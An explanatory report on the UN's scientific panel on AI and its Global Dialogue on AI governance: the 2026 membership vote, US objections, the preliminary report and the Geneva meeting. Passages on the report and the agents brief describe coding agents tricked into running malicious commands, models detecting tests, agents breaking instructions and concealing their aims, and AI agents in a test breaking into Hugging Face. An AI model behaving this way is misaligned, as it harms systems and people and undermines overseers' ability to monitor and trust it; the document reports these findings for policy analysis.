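Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). Guterres opened the call for candidates for the panel soon afterwards. More than 2,600 people were considered, about 65 for each seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres credited an "independent review" by the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system and the Office reports to Guterres, so the review was independent of governments but not of the UN.

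He announced his list on 4 February 2026. IISD (2026) names experts from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members come from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and ten from the EU. Most are AI specialists, but the list also includes Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and Sonia Livingstone, a British professor who studies children's lives online. Ressa later became Co-Chair alongside the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

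### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly could have appointed the panel's 40 members without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia and China voted in favour, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Russia had dissociated itself from the Compact in 2024, but it now had an expert on a body promised in the Compact. Argentina, which had also dissociated itself, neither opposed the list nor abstained.

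Very few member states opposed the list, but 72 have no recorded vote, compared with 28 on the 2024 motion against Russia's amendment. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the Group of 77, which supported the list.

The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". She called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

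Her warning about the UN dictating AI policy does not match the powers of the Panel, which cannot make rules or prescribe policy in its reports. The Dialogue could have more political influence, because governments may later cite its "common understandings" as agreed principles, but these would not bind the United States either. Her objection about transparency was stronger. Guterres had to publish the criteria for the open call, but the resolution did not require him to explain why these 40 people were chosen over the others.

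Other governments mostly responded by defending the UN's role. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on one another and that "no State can build" rules for this by itself, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Mexico praised the care taken over the selection and regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the whole list. The Group of 77 (2026) also regretted the vote, and said developing countries needed impartial scientific advice to design their own policies. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, so several close allies of the US publicly sided against it.

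Ukraine was one of those fifteen. It supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, who works on AI regulation and ethics. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this could be a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine registered its objection to Neznamov by abstaining on the whole list.

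### The change in US policy

Under President Joe Biden, the United States had supported the Compact with some reservations. In December 2024 its delegate called the Pact and its annexes "very significant agreements" and urged the budget committee not to postpone a decision on funding them.

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, did not force a vote on resolution 79/325 that August, so the General Assembly created the two AI bodies by consensus. The administration was willing to force votes, since at the same meeting it demanded one on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against. Letting the AI resolution pass without a vote did not necessarily mean that the administration supported it.

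By February 2026 the administration opposed both bodies outright. The Biden administration had reservations about how the UN should organise its work on AI, whereas Lovelace disputed that AI governance was the UN's business at all. The US vote had little effect on the Panel's membership. Members do not represent their governments, so two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still took their seats.

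### Political acceptance and scientific independence

Oweke mainly criticizes the Panel's design. Governments are more likely to use its findings if they feel it responds to their priorities, and they may ignore its reports if they have no part in it. But their involvement can make the findings less credible.

The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, deal with this by giving governments and scientists separate roles. Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES, and notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A panel that reports on AI every year could hardly work that way. Removing government approval makes the panel faster and harder to censor, but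 leaves governments less committed to its findings.

Negotiators from rich and poor countries agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology firms, yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such firms in the United States. Their expertise may be hard to find elsewhere, since industry funds so much AI research. But disclosure alone does not settle when members should stay out of drafting on subjects that affect their employers, and that question also applies to Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov.

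Governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, which compete for mandates and donors. The zero draft had named the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO to provide staff support. The adopted text refers instead to the whole UN system and its working group on AI. The three bodies still reviewed the candidates for the panel.

Oweke argues that governments settled for a vague resolution because they could not agree on more detailed principles. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Resolution 79/325 does not set out how the Panel should adopt its own rules on these matters.

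Supporters of the Panel wanted its members to fill that gap. Diplomats and experts met in New York a week before the vote, at an event co-hosted by Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), they called for clear rules on who writes, reviews and decides, along with peer review and transparent sources. They also recommended that reports explain disagreements between experts and the assumptions behind them, so that the Panel could acknowledge uncertainty and still reach conclusions. At the vote, the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, though the resolution does not require them to do so.

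## The first year of work and the state of implementation

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, which gave them less than five months to write their first report. Resolution 79/325 required them to present their findings at the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July. At the launch, Guterres called the report a "downpayment" and told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

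### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reviewed existing research, as its mandate requires. The members describe their report as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in every detail. This made it easier for 40 people to agree quickly, but readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted. In February, the United Kingdom had urged the Panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement, but the report has no section on methods.

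It also shows some signs of haste. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter it draws on gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, compared with 1940.

The Panel sorted its findings into seven domains:

| Domain | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | Progress has not slowed and may be accelerating |
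| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for a single task bring measurable gains where trained staff and infrastructure already exist |
| Economy | Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ about tenfold |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | In experiments, false claims written by AI persuaded people as well as true ones did |
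| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People use chatbots for companionship and mental health advice well ahead of the safety evidence |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but there is little evidence of how well they work |

The Panel's members assess AI capabilities mostly through standard tests. The best models' score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science problems, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent by 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. One study found that the length of the software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The Panel warns that models may have memorised published answers, and that a test is no longer useful for comparing the leading models once they all score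 nearly full marks.

The Panel's members worry most that safeguards are not keeping up. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it cites growing evidence that some already break them.

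Unequal access is a theme throughout the report. The United States hosts 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China hosts 15 per cent and the rest of the world hosts 10 per cent. Developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

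The members argue that access alone would not close this gap, because countries also need the skills and institutions to adapt and check the systems they use. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening worked because an existing care network made sure patients were treated afterwards.

The Panel calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Evidence on the labour market, for example, is unsettled. Employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that national institutions change the outcome. That may be right, but the two results are not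 directly comparable because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs.

Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the US think tank the Brookings Institution. But the Panel's text comes close to making some. The members write that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Ressa also made a judgement that is political as well as scientific when she said at the launch that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", as UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports.

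The members left many questions for the next report, which is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes that report as fuller and comprehensive. The members could not yet say whether time saved on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or how much easier AI makes it for private groups to develop biological weapons. They also found little evidence on the full environmental cost of AI, or on whether existing rules and voluntary codes work.

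### The brief on AI agents

The Panel had listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the possible subjects of its thematic briefs. Its first brief, published on 21 September 2026, instead covered a security breach. Between May and July, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers.

The members concluded that the incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control such agents, particularly as they become more capable and harder to monitor. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a republished UN News report, the members found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. They also raised the harder problem that current training methods can lead agents to pursue their own goals and conceal what they do. They considered incident reporting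 and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as models, but warned that these might not be enough.

The brief shows that the Panel can respond to an event within months. If the Panel had published only an annual report, governments would have had to wait until May 2027 for its assessment.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights in technology, gives 2,200 participants, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200. Guterres told the meeting that 193 nations were taking part, but the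 official count of 163 means that at least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

The two Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, organised the programme around four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI
- the divide between countries in skills, computing power and access
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

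The United States took part despite its vote against the Panel in February, but only at what Tanner and colleagues call "working level". They report that Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

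The same month, at a conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. At the ITU summit in Geneva, which overlapped with the Dialogue, a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool methods for testing AI models.

Russia was less prominent. Neither IISD nor Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions the country in its account of the meeting. Neznamov, the expert Ukraine had objected to, co-wrote the Panel's report.

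Developing countries pressed for practical help and for rules that work across borders. Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House explains as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting. One speaker in a United Nations transcript pointed out that 5G networks covered 70 per cent of people in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 but only 12 per cent in Africa. The speaker wanted countries to adopt compatible rules at a pace that suits their institutions. This is a more modest request than the Group of 77's 2025 call for shared governance frameworks, and easier to meet without a treaty.

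Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Companies would test for risks to children in any system that children can use, and the testing would have independent oversight. They would prevent their systems from producing sexual images of children, and would connect a child in distress with a human who can help. Guterres presented the pledge as a call to action and announced no signatories. He also repeated an earlier appeal to AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems, and said a few had taken first steps.

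### What the Co-Chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar published their Summary in September. It is their own account of the discussion, so governments did not negotiate or adopt it. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
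- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet.

Few governments would object to any of these. But *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, quotes López and Tammsaar as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Most of what governments would have to decide is therefore still open. Guterres had asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to test them. Neither is among the four areas, although safety was one of the Dialogue's themes.

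### Are the two bodies useful?

The Dialogue produced no binding outcomes, and the resolution gave it no power to. It is fairer to judge it by whether it moved governments towards shared practice. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the first two sessions, including a global framework for evaluating advanced AI and a declaration on information integrity. The Geneva session ended with a summary, so all six are left for the New York session.

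At a closed Brookings discussion on 23 July, several experts thought the Geneva talks had given governments of the global South their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the talks abstract and the path forward unclear. Chatham House accepts that the UN cannot bind the United States or China, but argues that it can help other countries link their existing initiatives and make their rules compatible. A company could then show that it meets several countries' requirements without paying for separate certification in each. Governments would still have to do the technical work between the annual sessions.

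The Panel's work overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose first author is also Bengio. More than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations guided that report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The Panel cites the safety report for several claims about testing and for the evidence dilemma, which is the main idea of the Panel's own report.

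The strongest argument for the Panel is that it has a broader remit and a mandate from the Assembly. Its members also assess farming, schooling and language, and must present their findings to governments every year. On the risks of advanced AI, the preliminary report adds little to the earlier one. But governments that had no part in the earlier report may find it easier to rely on a panel the Assembly appointed.

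Other meetings also compete for attention. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met AI executives in France, the UN held its Dialogue, the ITU held a summit, and China hosted its conference. The ITU also launched a commission whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The Panel considers existing summits and standards bodies useful but calls each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". With another AI summit planned for Switzerland in 2027, smaller delegations will have to choose which meetings to attend.

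The split between the United States and China limits what any UN forum can achieve, but many governments are avoiding a choice between the UN and the two powers. In late June, 34 countries joined a US-led statement on AI that favours growth. The statement came from Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and AI supply chains. Its new partners included Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Joining a US-led group evidently did not stop either country from putting effort into the UN process.

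The weakest point is the UN bodies' influence over companies. According to the Panel, private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and make their own decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Neither UN body can demand information from them. The Panel's account of how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws draws on publications by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used the model. The Panel's members therefore depend on what developers disclose, a problem they describe for outsiders in general.

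National governments have more leverage. In June 2026 the United States, where many of the leading firms are based, chose a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The Panel can still give lawmakers evidence, as it did with the brief on agents, but only governments can impose obligations based on it.

### Money and the wider Pact

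Funding for AI capacity-building has moved slowly. The Compact asked Guterres to submit voluntary financing options by September 2025. In July 2026 he told the Dialogue that he would "shortly" send the Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He said private investment in AI infrastructure was almost half a trillion dollars in 2025, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share training and expertise, but the network does not fund computing power.

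A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that 66 UN entities already had 623 capacity-building initiatives, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of these involved more than one entity, and the portfolio contained far more AI tools and research products than training. The figures don't show how much money reached developing countries or how many people learned from the projects.

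Progress on two other commitments is easier to check. In the Compact, governments promised to help connect the 2.6 billion people who were then offline. The ITU put the number at 2.2 billion in July 2026. Internet use was already growing before the Compact, so the fall is weak evidence that the Compact helped. At that pace, governments would miss their 2030 target. In the Pact, they promised to urgently advance talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Guterres told the Dialogue that such weapons must be banned under international law and that states were "already at the discussion table", so the talks had not yet produced the ban he wants.

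The UN's budget crisis makes all of this harder because both AI bodies depend on existing UN staff and on donations. Chatham House suggests continuing to hold the Dialogue alongside ITU summits, partly to save money, but with independent safeguards against corporate influence.

### The reviews of 2027 and 2028

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the United Nations, the President of the Assembly appointed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026. They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar because they must also seek agreement among governments on the "common understandings" that feed into the review of the Compact.

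Tanner and colleagues place that review alongside the May session, but the Center on International Cooperation dates it to September 2027, which fits the resolution. Governments could treat it as a check on progress, or use it to renew, change or end the Dialogue. The disagreement over scope and institutions that López and Tammsaar recorded will therefore return at the review, where the Assembly can act on it.

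The Dialogue's future is less secure than the Panel's. Its mandate covers only one more session, whereas the Panel's members serve until early 2029. More than 500 of the written submissions before the Geneva meeting asked for the process to continue. Guterres, who has championed both bodies, leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority. The review of the whole Pact follows in September 2028.
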